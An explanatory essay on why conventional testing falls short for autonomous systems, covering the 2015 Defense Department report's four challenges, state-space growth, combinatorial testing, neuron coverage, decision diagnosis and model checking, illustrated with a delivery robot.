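# Verification and validation of autonomous systems: why conventional testing falls short

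## What are verification and validation, and what did the 2015 report find?

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Makers of aircraft, cars and weapons have done both for decades, mostly by testing, and regulators and military officials use the results to decide whether to let a system into service.

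This practice is difficult to apply to autonomous systems, which are machines that choose their own responses to situations nobody programmed in advance. Examples include a driverless taxi and a drone that replans its route when a storm blocks the old one. In May 2015 a working group of American military research and test organisations tried to explain the difficulty in the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015‐2018* (2015), hereafter the 2015 report. The report lists four obstacles: state-space explosion, unpredictable environments, emergent behaviour and human-machine communication.

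### The basic terms, with a delivery robot as the example

A small wheeled robot that carries parcels along pavements might have to cross a road 9 metres wide. At 1.5 metres per second, the crossing takes 6 seconds. Its makers add a 2-second margin and write a requirement that the robot shall leave the kerb only if no vehicle, at its present speed, would reach the crossing within 8 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers about 111 metres in that time.

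To verify the requirement, testers drive a car at 50 km/h along a closed track. When the car is 100 metres, or 7.2 seconds, away, the robot has to wait. At 120 metres, or 8.6 seconds, it may go. The testers repeat this at other speeds, at dusk and in rain. If the robot gets every case right, they have verified the requirement for the conditions they tried.

The robot can still fail validation. On a busy street at five in the afternoon, an 8-second gap may not come until the traffic thins out, so the robot will wait at the kerb even though it meets its requirement. For the working group, verification answers the question "Did you build the system correctly?", and validation answers whether the system is the right solution to the problem. Validation is harder to turn into a checklist because, as *Autonomics* (2019) points out, users often cannot state a need until they see a prototype that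 fails to meet it. Usage varies a little between fields. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) use "verification" for the whole process of establishing justified confidence that a system is safe and correct.

Every test also needs a *test oracle*, which is the rule, person or program that decides whether an observed behaviour was correct. On the track, the oracle is a rule that divides the car's distance by its speed. On the street, a driver slows to 20 km/h at 40 metres and waves the robot across. The car is still 7.2 seconds away, so by the rule the robot is right to stay put. A human tester watching this would probably mark it as a failure. When two sensible oracles disagree, or nobody can write one down, testers can record what the robot did but can't determine whether it was correct.

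Military programmes divide their trials into two phases. In *developmental testing*, such as the track trials, engineers test the system against its specification while they are still building it, usually under controlled conditions. In *operational testing*, ordinary users try it in realistic conditions before it enters service, as a courier firm would by using it on real streets for a month. Testers in both phases supply evidence, but someone else accepts the risk. Neither phase amounts to *certification*, an approval authority's formal acknowledgment that a system meets specific requirements.

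### The V model and the habit of testing late

Engineers commonly draw the development of a complex system as a letter V. The left arm runs downwards from what users need, through system requirements and architecture, to the design of single components. Code and hardware are at the bottom. The right arm runs upwards through tests of components, assembled parts and the whole system to trials with users. Each step on the right checks the step at the same height on the left. For the delivery robot, a bench test checks the brakes against their specification, the track trial checks the robot against the 8-second rule, and the street trial checks whether customers get their parcels as they want.

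Time runs from left to right across the V, so the complete system is tested near the end, once it exists. Conventional certification developed around this order. Engineers fix a list of requirements early, testers work through it late, and the approval authority can then check the result for each requirement. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a study by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes testers performing a test repeatedly, measuring the response and comparing it with a documented specification. This works well for much ordinary machinery because a few test points can cover a wide range of conditions. A brake that stops a vehicle in good time from 40 km/h and from 60 km/h will almost certainly do so from 50 km/h.

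Testers can't assume that decision-making software will behave predictably between test points, and it can also depart from the test plan. The Defense Science Board found that safety staff on American test ranges confine unmanned vehicles to preplanned paths. Leaving the path often ends the test, and in many cases the range's termination system destroys or damages the vehicle. Range staff can't easily tell whether an aircraft that leaves its path has chosen a better route or is out of control.

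Carmakers ran into a related mismatch. Their main functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, calls for source code inspection and structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have executed. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) argued that such techniques do not carry over to deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on as many as hundreds of millions of numerical weights. A test can execute every line of code that uses those weights and still reveal very little about how the network will respond to a new picture of a pedestrian.

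Late checking is also a problem because faults then surface in the final trials, when redesign costs most. The working group held that testing gets harder the less checking engineers do at design time, and complained that programmes gave relatively little attention to verifying requirements, architectures and early models. Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory proposed to "flatten" the V by checking during and between all stages of development, so that most of the evidence exists before the final trials, which then confirm it. Official guidance has since moved in the same direction. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes continuous testing among its methods.

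### Automation and autonomy

The working group took its definitions of automated and autonomous systems from the Air Force Research Laboratory. An *automated* system operates with little or no human involvement but performs only the specific actions its designers gave it, typically by following simple rules. An *autonomous* system has "intelligence-based capabilities" that let it respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. The delivery robot is automated when it applies the 8-second rule, but autonomous when it finds a van parked across the dropped kerb and works out somewhere else to cross.

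Under this definition, a system is autonomous only to the extent that it can handle situations nobody anticipated. No test plan can list those situations, so the shortfall of conventional testing follows almost from the definition itself. The Defense Science Board defined autonomy more broadly. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing by the head of the working group's parent body, quotes the Board's definition of autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within specified boundaries, self-governing. By that standard, an ordinary autopilot has some autonomy, and engineers have been certifying autopilots for a long time.

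The 2015 report's diagnosis therefore applies to the narrower class of machines, and in most real products to only some functions. The Board advised against ranking whole vehicles by "level of autonomy" because the split of work between person and computer can change from one phase of a mission to the next.

### Where the 2015 report came from

The complaint about missing methods was several years old by then. A 2010 US Air Force science study, quoted in the 2015 report, concluded that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems, but that only fairly low levels of autonomy could be certified without suitable verification and validation methods. On 19 April 2011 the Secretary of Defense made autonomy one of seven priority areas for research spending in fiscal years 2013 to 2017. The Pentagon's research office set up a council for it, later renamed the Autonomy Community of Interest,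 which formed four working groups. One covered testing, and the others covered perception and reasoning, teams of machines, and the interaction of machines and people. The department's autonomy research budget was modest. Bornstein put it at $149 million for fiscal 2015.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board reported that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before it went into the field, because urgent combat needs had pushed prototypes into service first. The Board asked for research on, among other things, how to define test cases and expected results (the test-oracle problem) for systems that respond to complex surroundings in ways nobody can fully enumerate.

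This fact shows how poorly the test system was working, but it also means that nobody had yet taken a military autonomous system all the way through the conventional process and seen it fail. The case against conventional testing therefore rested on reasoning about what such systems would be like.

The testing group and the Air Force Research Laboratory held workshops in fiscal 2013 to work out that reasoning. The four challenges appeared in a 2014 laboratory report by Clark, Kearns and colleagues, *Test and Evaluation, Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Challenge Exploration*. According to Borg and colleagues, the report resulted from a year-long study with three workshops, for industry, academia and government agencies. Bornstein presented the same four challenges as "hard problems" in March 2015, and the strategy followed in May.

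### The four challenges

*State-space explosion* comes first in the list. A system's state space is the set of all possible combinations of its inputs, memory contents and surroundings. The working group argued that an autonomous system's decisions are either non-deterministic, so that one input can lead to several outcomes, or too complex to enumerate, and that the space grows exponentially with the number of conditions, factors and interactions, so nobody can search it exhaustively. The group also concluded that, without an enumerated baseline to compare against, there were no established metrics for judging success.

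In this passage, the working group treats the number of states and non-determinism as one difficulty, but they call for different remedies and are best considered separately. A fully deterministic program can have far too many states to test, while a machine that behaves randomly but has only ten states can be tested by running it many times.

In the entry on *unpredictable environments*, the working group noted that people buy autonomous systems to work in conditions their makers never tried. Those conditions include other actors who make their own decisions in response to the machine. The machine's decisions can also depend on what happened earlier, so testers have to consider sequences of situations as well as single ones. The working group judged the systems then in service to be brittle, meaning that their software coped badly with errors and new situations. Adaptive algorithms might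 cure the brittleness, but someone then has to assure correct behaviour in countless conditions.

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour that arises from interactions between parts or systems and does not appear when testers try each one alone. The working group mostly raised questions about it, asking how engineers can capture enough of the interactions to understand the unintended consequences, and whether a designer can find or constrain the harmful ones. They also doubted whether design of experiments, the statistical method of choosing a few test runs that reveal the effects of many factors, would work for systems that adapt. Small, seemingly insignificant factors can together produce emergent behaviour, they noted, which is a problem because testers usually leave such factors out to keep a programme affordable.

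The working group used the category *human-machine communication* to cover the handover of control between operator and machine, and the trust this requires. They defined trust as the standing a system has in people's minds, not a trait of the system itself. They wrote that current certification removes the need for trust by exercising "all possible operational vignettes" in simulation and test. When that is impossible, people need another basis for trusting the system.

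Software testing was incomplete even before autonomy. A few pages later, in the passage on run-time monitoring, the working group corrected itself, calling it a "misguided assumption" that anyone tests current software exhaustively. Software goes through quality steps and checklists that raise confidence in it, and then people use it. With autonomy, engineers lose two things that made incomplete testing tolerable: fairly predictable behaviour between the test points, and a human operator who could step in to make up for brittle software.

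### How each obstacle makes the next one worse

Testing the delivery robot beside an empty road is manageable. Testers vary the width, slope, light and weather. With a driver present, they also have to cover sequences of actions and responses that can branch at every step. If the robot edges forward, the driver may brake, swerve or speed up, and the robot will respond to whichever she does. According to the working group, this feedback loop makes an already unmanageable state space much larger.

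Two robots crossing a road from opposite kerbs could each predict the other's path, give way and stop in the middle of the road, even though each has passed its own tests. To find that fault before the public does, testers have to test pairs of robots, then groups, then groups running different versions of the software.

However long the team tests, it will cover only a small fraction of the possible situations. An operator watching over a radio link then has to decide whether to let the robot cross in a snowstorm. No one tested that case, so she has to rely on her trust in the robot. The working group cited research showing that people misuse automation when they trust it too much and leave it unused when they trust it too little. The operator's interventions are also new inputs to the robot, which makes her another unpredictable actor in its surroundings.

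The argument is persuasive except for its last step, which treats human-machine communication as a consequence of incomplete testing. This understates the importance of communication, because a handover can fail even with a thoroughly tested machine if the person taking over is busy with something else. The Defense Science Board had treated the division of work between people and computers as the centre of the design problem, however well the machine had been tested.

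### Gaps and goals

After describing the challenges, the working group listed six gaps in existing practice and five research goals. It did not pair the two lists, so the right-hand column below gives the goal closest to each gap.

| Gap | What was missing in 2015 | Closest goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verifiable requirements | Clear, testable requirements and measures, especially about surroundings and work with people | Goal 1: tools that turn requirements into precise, traceable and, where possible, mathematical statements |
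| 2. Modelling, design and interface standards | Shared models that link requirements to design over a system's whole life | Goal 2: design methods that produce evidence, including proofs, at every level |
| 3. Test capabilities | Ranges, test beds and skills for systems that learn and adapt | Goal 3: evidence that accumulates from early research through to operational testing |
| 4. Reliance on the operator | A substitute for the human who compensates for brittle software | None of its own |
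| 5. Run-time checks | Ways to bound a learning system while it is in use | Goal 4: monitoring, prediction and recovery during operation |
| 6. Re-use of evidence | Safety arguments that are less manual and subjective, and that serve more than once | Goals 3 and 5: stored test results, and reusable assurance cases |

An assurance case, in the last row, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

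The empty cell in the fourth row is odd, given that human-machine communication was one of the four challenges. It may be empty because a sister group worked solely on human interaction. Still, none of the five goals covers how to test a person and a machine together.

Cost was a second motive for the goals. The working group warned that the rising cost of testing was already leading programmes to accept more risk. It added that statistical design of experiments lacked the mathematics to produce an affordable set of test runs for non-deterministic software.

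### What kind of evidence the list is, and who took it up

The 2015 report is a plan for spending research money. It contains no experiments, measurements of failure rates or comparisons of methods by the working group. The four challenges are based on the judgement of workshop participants and the earlier studies they cited, and the working group was making a forecast when it called them "enduring". Many contributors worked in military laboratories that do this kind of research. Researchers who list open problems will tend to favour those that research can solve over questions such as who should set the standards.

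The fullest early comparison from outside defence is the automotive review by Borg and colleagues, who took the list of challenges from the 2014 laboratory report. They held six workshops with Swedish car-industry experts, followed citations outwards from 14 papers until they had 64, and surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries in summer 2017. They concluded that two of the four challenges matched their own findings: state-space explosion, which the academic papers stressed, and unpredictable environments, which the team equated with the practitioners' emphasis on robustness. Of the 49 practitioners, 29 rated robustness extremely important.

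The agreement is real, but the evidence for it is limited. State-space explosion appeared most often in the literature, with six separate mentions in four papers. Robustness came next, with four mentions in four papers, one of which was the Air Force laboratory's own report. The survey respondents were volunteers, 38 of them working mainly in Europe, and 12 didn't rate state-space explosion.

The team's seven categories of challenges do not include emergent behaviour or human-machine communication. This omission is only weak evidence against the importance of either, because the project studied neural networks that interpret camera images inside a single car and was unlikely to come across fleets that interfere with one another.

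The survey supports the general complaint. Of the 49 respondents, 29 said their organisations found verification and validation of machine-learning features particularly challenging, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared for it. The published papers mostly proposed formal methods, control theory or probabilistic methods as remedies, but the practitioners preferred simulated test cases, which 18 of them called extremely promising.

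*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) summarises two lists of challenges from other reviewers, each also with four entries. The first, on autonomous vehicles, consists of a complex and unpredictable world, doubts about existing automotive test methods, incompatible safety standards and certification, and problems that come with machine learning. The second consists of unpredictable environments, the complexity of systems and scenarios, access to data, and missing standards and guidelines. Both lists include unpredictable surroundings and a lack of suitable standards. The working group had classed the lack of standards as a gap rather than a challenge. Neither list includes emergent behaviour or human-machine communication.

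## Why can't every state of an autonomous system be tested?

The delivery robot's track trial varied little more than the speed and distance of one car. A fuller plan might cover twelve factors: light, weather, road width, slope, surface, the speed, distance and type of the nearest vehicle, pedestrians, parked vehicles, the robot's load and its battery charge. If each factor has only four levels, such as dry, drizzle, heavy rain and snow for weather, there are 4¹² = 16,777,216 combinations. Testing them all day and night, at one minute each, would take about 32 years, and adding a thirteenth factor with four levels would increase that to about 128 years.

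A thousand simulators running side by side could finish the thirty-two years of testing in under twelve days. But if the robot's behaviour in one situation can depend on the nine before it, testers have to count sequences of ten situations, and there are 4¹²⁰ of those, or about 10⁷². That figure is too high for a real street, where the road does not change width every minute. If only three of the twelve factors can change from one situation to the next, the count falls to 4³⁹, or about 3 × 10²³, and the thousand simulators would still need hundreds of trillions of years.

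A system can have a huge number of possible inputs and still be testable. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testers have tried only a tiny fraction of them. People trust the program anyway because it handles every pair with the same few operations. Testers can sort the inputs into groups that the program treats alike and try a few from each.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research corporation that works for the US government. Ordinary tests are enough for anti-lock brakes, which compare a simple sensor reading with a threshold, but not for machines that merge many kinds of sensor data, maintain a model of their surroundings and work out their own courses of action. These machines have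 state spaces too big to search, and their responses are so irregular that testers can no longer tell which cases to group together.

### Camera images and spoken orders

The twelve factors are a tester's description of the street, but the robot's software receives a camera image. Even a small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 colour values, each from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has about 2.2 million digits. Nearly all of these images are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody can write a rule that picks out the ones a robot might meet. An enormous number of different images fit the description "drizzle, dusk, one parked van", and a tester who tries one of them assumes that the network treats the rest alike.

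Language is another input with no complete list of possible values. *Autonomics* predicted that future vehicles would face spoken police instructions, and it gave the example of a worker telling a factory delivery vehicle to "use the handicap ramp behind building C". Ten words from a vocabulary of a thousand make 10³⁰ possible strings. If only one in a billion billion is a sensible order, 10¹² orders remain, and testing each for one minute would take almost two million years. An order can also change which behaviour is correct. The ramp is the wrong route until someone tells the vehicle to take it, so the test oracle has to interpret the order too.

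In 2019 this was mostly a forecast. Engineers have since connected language models, the software behind chatbots, to robots. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes an early example, Google's SayCan of April 2022. SayCan's language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, and other software carried them out. Testers could at least try each step separately. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can directly specify the positions of a robot's gripper, although it stops for seconds at a time to compute the next movement.

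In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and ten household and industrial tasks. Each of the nine models wrote and ran code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. A model practised each task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details.

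The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. All nine models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. None of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Ten scenes per task is a very small sample. A model that fails one scene in ten would still pass ten in a row about a third of the time. The models also write control code as they go, so a pass in one scene may apply only to a program that never runs again. Plain-language warnings were also weak constraints. In a separate experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine models broke it at least once.

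The choice of tasks can also decide the result. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the simulation ranking of *RoboDojo* (2026), an academic benchmark for robot control that includes eight tasks with instructions the models did not see in training. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined the individual results behind the average over the benchmark's 42 simulated tasks. Astra did very well where general knowledge helped, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. With a couple more precision tasks, another model might have ranked first.

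### Size, chance, memory and learning

Size, non-determinism, memory and learning are four separate problems, and each makes a different method fail. The Department of Defense's 2015 report treats the first two as one problem.

A large number of possible states, by itself, only prevents testers from checking every one. If a system is deterministic, carries nothing over from one case to the next and never changes, it will pass any test it has passed before. Testers can then concentrate on choosing cases well, or try to prove properties of all cases at once.

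**Non-determinism** means that one trial of each case is not enough. A machine with the same memory and the same input can behave differently from one trial to the next, perhaps because its software draws random numbers or because two processes finish in a different order. A robot that wrongly pulls out in one of every hundred identical crossings has a 90 per cent chance of passing ten trials in a row. Testers therefore have to repeat each case and report a failure rate. Ten trials per case would lengthen the 32-year plan to about 320 years.

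Tests that begin from a clean start miss behaviour that **depends on past events**. A deterministic robot may record that a van blocked the dropped kerb yesterday and take a detour today, though the kerb is now clear. Repeating the crossing with the robot's memory cleared will never reveal this. To tell whether varying results come from memory or chance, testers can restore the same saved copy of the robot's memory before each run. If the results still vary, chance is involved.

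Some of the literature blurs this distinction. *Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Helle, Schamai and Strobel, 2016), a review by Airbus researchers, uses the heading "non-deterministic behaviour" for systems that react differently to the same input because their knowledge has changed. Such a system may be entirely deterministic, in which case repeated trials are the wrong remedy.

Artificial Analysis started every scored episode from a copy of the same files, so nothing in one episode could affect the score of the next. The tests therefore left out the months of accumulated notes that a robot in somebody's home might well have.

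Some evidence suggests that results on short tasks carry over poorly to long ones. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, covers the first results of Robots' Last Exam, a simulated benchmark published on 28 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 isolated tasks, each with a prepared starting position. Nine models attempted 16 complete workflows through a simulated two-armed robot, and none completed any of them.

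Part of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If each step succeeds 46 times in 80, five independent steps will all succeed only about 6 per cent of the time. The body also matters, since Fable 5.2 completed five of the workflows when it controlled free-moving grippers instead. But each step in a workflow also starts from whatever state the previous step left, and tests with prepared starting positions don't cover those states.

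**Learning after the test** invalidates the test evidence, because the system in service is no longer the one that testers examined. Helle and colleagues find that three families of methods all fail for systems that keep learning. Proof at design time cannot include knowledge that the system acquires later. Testing assumes that the system will behave in the field as it did during the test. Fault tolerance, meaning error detection and recovery, requires designers to specify the correct behaviour, which they cannot do for every working condition of an adaptive system.

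This argument is convincing for machines that keep learning, but not for autonomous systems in general. A maker can freeze a network's weights before the final tests, though the system then loses the adaptation that the working group hoped would cure brittleness. Sparrow and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a fielded system may learn but may act on its new conclusions only after people have examined them. Freezing a language model's weights would not be enough, because the notes and code it saves can also change its behaviour.

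Ordinary engineering changes can have the same effect as learning. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra model directed robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. The model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with new control software, although the model itself was unchanged. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Researchers at Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model and control software tested, and testers have to reassess the system when either changes.

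### What a coverage figure counts

Testers who can't run every case still want to know how much they have covered. For ordinary software, they measure structural coverage. The simplest measure counts the lines executed. Branch coverage is the share of the program's branches that the tests have taken. Critical aviation software must meet a stricter standard, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

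These figures are useful because programmers usually put different behaviour in different branches. The delivery robot's 8-second rule has one branch for "wait" and one for "go", so if no test takes the "go" branch, that behaviour is obviously untested.

A neural network has hardly any branches of this kind. Its code multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, typically sets negative sums to zero, and repeats these steps for the next layer. Processing one picture of an empty road executes practically all of this code, so Borg and colleagues were right to doubt structural coverage.

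Researchers have proposed measuring activity inside the network instead. In 2017, Pei and colleagues introduced the testing tool DeepXplore and with it *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons (its small computing units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In their experiments, ten pictures executed all the code but activated no more than about a third of the neurons. Ma and colleagues refined the idea in 2018 by dividing the range of outputs each neuron produced in training into sections and counting how many sections the tests reached. In 2019, Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed *surprise adequacy*, which measures how far the activity caused by a test input is from the activity caused by the training data.

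The link between active neurons and correct behaviour is weak. A branch in a program usually has a purpose that a tester can read, but a neuron's threshold is arbitrary, and many different pictures can push the neuron over it. In a 2020 study, Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test pictures to raise neuron coverage and found that higher coverage went with fewer detected defects and less natural pictures. Surprise seems more promising for picking out unusual inputs to examine more closely, but testers can't use any of these measures to decide when to stop testing.

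### Combinatorial testing

Another approach is to count combinations of conditions in the outside world. *Combinatorial testing* covers every combination of a few factors at a time, but not every combination of all the factors.

Its basic tool is the covering array, a table with one row per test and one column per factor. In the notation of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an array of strength *t* has *k* factors, each with *v* levels, or possible values. For any *t* columns, every combination of levels appears in at least one row. Four yes/no factors have 16 full combinations, but five tests cover every combination of values for any two factors. One test sets every factor to "no", and each of the other four sets a different factor to "no" and the rest to "yes".

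Failure records support testing only small combinations of factors. In 2004 Kuhn and colleagues published an analysis for NIST of failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two factors were enough to trigger about 97 per cent of the medical-device failures and 70 per cent of the web server failures. No failure in the collection required more than six factors.

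For the twelve-factor street, there are 495 ways to choose four factors. Each choice has 4⁴ = 256 combinations of levels, which makes 126,720 four-way combinations to cover. Any plan that covers them all needs at least 256 runs, because each run tests only one of the 256 combinations for a given choice of four factors.

Averaging gives an upper limit on the number of runs needed. A randomly chosen test has a 1 in 256 chance of containing any given four-way combination, so on average it covers 1/256 of the combinations still missing. At least one possible test must cover that many or more. If testers pick such a test every time, at most 126,720 × (255/256)ᴺ combinations are missing after N runs. That limit falls below one at N = 3,003, so by then no combinations are missing. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table.

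| Factors combined | Combinations to cover | Fewest runs conceivable | Runs that certainly suffice | Time for those runs, at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,056 | 16 | 108 | under 2 hours |
| 3 | 14,080 | 64 | 607 | 10 hours |
| 4 | 126,720 | 256 | 3,003 | 50 hours |
| 5 | 811,008 | 1,024 | 13,926 | 10 days |
| 6 | 3,784,704 | 4,096 | about 62,000 | 43 days |

Good arrays need fewer runs than this guarantee allows. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* (2008) lists an array that covers every four-way combination of twelve factors with six levels each in 4,295 runs, while the argument above guarantees an array of about 17,300. Finding the smallest array is still a hard mathematical problem, and the best known results come from many different methods (*Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, 2025). Testers rarely need the smallest one, though. If robots failed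 the way Kuhn's web server did, 43 days of testing would exercise every combination that mattered, compared with 32 years for the full set.

There are good reasons to doubt that Kuhn's findings apply to autonomous systems. The failures in Kuhn's collection came from conventional software, in which a fault often sits behind a branch that tests two or three conditions. A network that interprets camera images combines thousands of pixel values at every step, and a change spread over a whole picture, too faint for people to see, can flip its answer. Described in pixels, that is an interaction of thousands of factors. It might still be simple when described in terms of weather and traffic, but we can't tell from the old failure records. They also contain only failures that somebody noticed and explained, which probably favours the simple ones.

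Another weakness of covering arrays is that they treat everything within a level as the same. Understanding Robots describes a Fauna Robotics robot that walked well on almost every surface until one very rough, high-friction carpet tripped it. A test plan with "carpet" as a level could have marked that carpet as covered without testing it. With a non-deterministic machine, testing each combination once also gives little information about how often that combination leads to a failure.

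Covering arrays may be more useful for learned components as a check on data that already exist. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to calculate the share of *t*-way combinations that any set of tests contains. In the twelve-factor example, five hundred randomly chosen street scenes would include practically every pair, about 86 per cent of the four-way combinations and only 11 or 12 per cent of the six-way ones. Engineers can then see, for example, that they have no pictures of a child beside a parked van in snow at dusk, and collect some. This shows them where evidence is missing, but not how the network would behave in those conditions.

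### Judging decisions from the inside

Sparrow and colleagues assume that the cases can't all be enumerated. They argue that testing a sample isn't enough either, because nobody knows how often each situation will occur in service. They conclude that pass-or-fail results from whole missions can never establish that a machine decides dependably, so testers also need to see why it acted as it did.

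A decision can be divided into perception, reasoning and selection. If a delivery robot stays at the kerb when the road is clear, its perception software may have mistaken a picture of a car on a billboard for a real car. Its reasoning software may have wrongly predicted that a parked car was about to pull out. Or both may have been right, and the selection software gave too much weight to caution. An observer would see the same behaviour in each case, but each fault needs a different repair and will show up in different untested situations.

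To locate a fault, testers record the sensor data and the machine's world model, the internal database that its decision software consults. They compare the world model with what was really on the street, then check whether the later stages produced sensible results from it. A world model can be wrong, or it can be accurate but incomplete. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a car that measures the grip of its wheels but has no information about temperature or recent weather, and so brakes worse on ice than it could. If the fault lies in a trained component, testers must also determine whether the algorithm or the training data is to blame. A network trained only on house cats and tigers will probably do badly with cougars, even if its code has no bugs.

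The diagnosis should also show whether anyone can fix the problem. The paper's example is a Doppler radar, which detects targets by their motion. If it misses fast-moving targets, something is broken and engineers can repair it. Lowering the detection threshold finds more slow targets but raises more false alarms, so someone has to choose a balance. A stationary target may look exactly like the objects around it, and then perhaps no design will work. Sparrow and colleagues point to two Tesla cars on Autopilot that hit stationary fire engines at 60 mph. Autopilot ignored radar returns from stationary objects to avoid constant false alarms, and left those obstacles to the driver. It had probably worked as its designers intended, so it might well have passed a test against its specification.

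Possible explanations for why an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 range from a misidentified object to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report in 2019 found faults at more than one stage, which engineers could not have identified from a record showing only that the car failed to stop. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and each time discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path properly. When it finally identified an emergency, a built-in delay held back the braking for one second.

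Diagnosis can make testing more efficient, because a tester who knows the cause of one failure can look for similar failures. Sparrow and colleagues consider this kind of directed search one of the keys to the state-space problem. Helle and colleagues describe an early version by Nguyen and others, in which a program scores each test by how the system performed and then evolves more demanding tests.

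The method's main weakness is that it depends on being able to read the machine's internal records. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that some AI designs have no clear boundary between perception, reasoning and selection, and that a machine's world model may be nothing like a person's. A network trained to turn camera images directly into steering commands may have no separate world model to inspect.

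The paper also leaves open how much exploration is enough. It proposes judging this with an assurance case that draws on all the available evidence, and cites weapons with explosive or other energetic materials as a precedent. The military fields these weapons after analyses put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million, which is far too low to confirm by testing. The precedent seems weaker than the paper suggests, because engineers understand how explosives go off well enough to calculate such limits, whereas many autonomous systems, according to the paper, lack a theory to predict which problems will be easy and which hard. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook still lists unknown performance in untested scenarios as a problem with black-box AI components.

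## How far can mathematical proof replace testing?

A proof can cover every case at once, whereas testers try a sample of cases and argue that the rest will turn out the same. For example, algebra can prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number without anyone trying the pairs. *Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property. The working group had a lot of confidence in it in 2015, when two of its five goals called for requirements in mathematical form and for proofs at every level of design.

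### Model checking a robot and a door

*Model checking* is formal verification by exhaustive search. An engineer writes a simplified model of the system, and a program examines every state the model can reach.

Suppose the delivery robot returns to its depot through an automatic door. The robot can be outside, in the doorway, or inside, and the door can be open or closed, so there are six combinations. The robot may enter the doorway if the door is open, and the door may close if the doorway is empty. Both act at the same moment, using sensor readings taken just before. The property to prove is that the door is never closed while the robot is in the doorway.

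The program starts with the robot outside a closed door and lists every state that can come next. Once the door opens, the robot can enter, but the door can also close because the doorway is empty. If both happen at once, the door closes on the robot. The program stops and prints these steps as a *counterexample*. Testers could easily miss this fault because it appears only when the two movements coincide.

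To fix it, the engineer adds a warning stage. An open door must flash a light for one step before closing. It reopens if anything is in the doorway, and the robot may not enter during a warning. There are now nine combinations, and the program searches again.

| Robot and door now | What can come next |
|---|---|
| Outside, closed | Outside, with the door closed or open |
| Outside, open | Outside or in the doorway, with the door open or warning |
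| Outside, warning | Outside, closed |
| In the doorway, open | In the doorway or inside, with the door open or warning |
| In the doorway, warning | In the doorway or inside, with the door open |
| Inside, open | Inside, with the door open or warning |
| Inside, warning | Inside, closed |
| Inside, closed | Inside, with the door closed or open |

Every state in the right-hand column also appears on the left, so the search is complete. It reaches every combination except a robot in the doorway with the door closed. This proves the property for every possible run of the model, however long.

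The same table shows that the robot may never get home. The rules don't force the door to open, so the model can stay in its starting state forever. Engineers distinguish *safety* properties, which rule out something bad, from *liveness* properties, which require something good to happen eventually. They have to prove both, because a robot that never moves could satisfy the safety properties without ever getting home.

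### Ways to keep the search small

With twenty robots sharing the door, the model would have 3²¹ states, or about ten billion, and could reach about seven billion of them. *Symbolic model checking* avoids listing them by storing sets of states as logical formulas. One short formula, "the door is not closed or no robot is in the doorway," describes all seven billion. Burch, Clarke and colleagues showed in 1990 that this method could handle models with more than 10²⁰ states, provided the models were regular enough to have compact formulas. Arithmetic often breaks that regularity. Control software multiplies constantly, and Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagrams symbolic model checkers used to store formulas grow exponentially when they represent multiplication.

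Engineers can also do the search with a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. They ask whether any run of fifty steps ends in a crash, and the solver either produces such a run or shows that none exists. Ruling out crashes in longer runs requires a further argument.

*Abstraction* removes detail that the property doesn't depend on. For the twenty robots, the engineer can record only whether the doorway is occupied, which leaves six combinations of doorway and door. The search reaches all of them except a closed door with an occupied doorway. Because the small model allows every move the large one does, the proof holds for twenty robots or two thousand. Researchers use similar abstractions in proofs about swarms.

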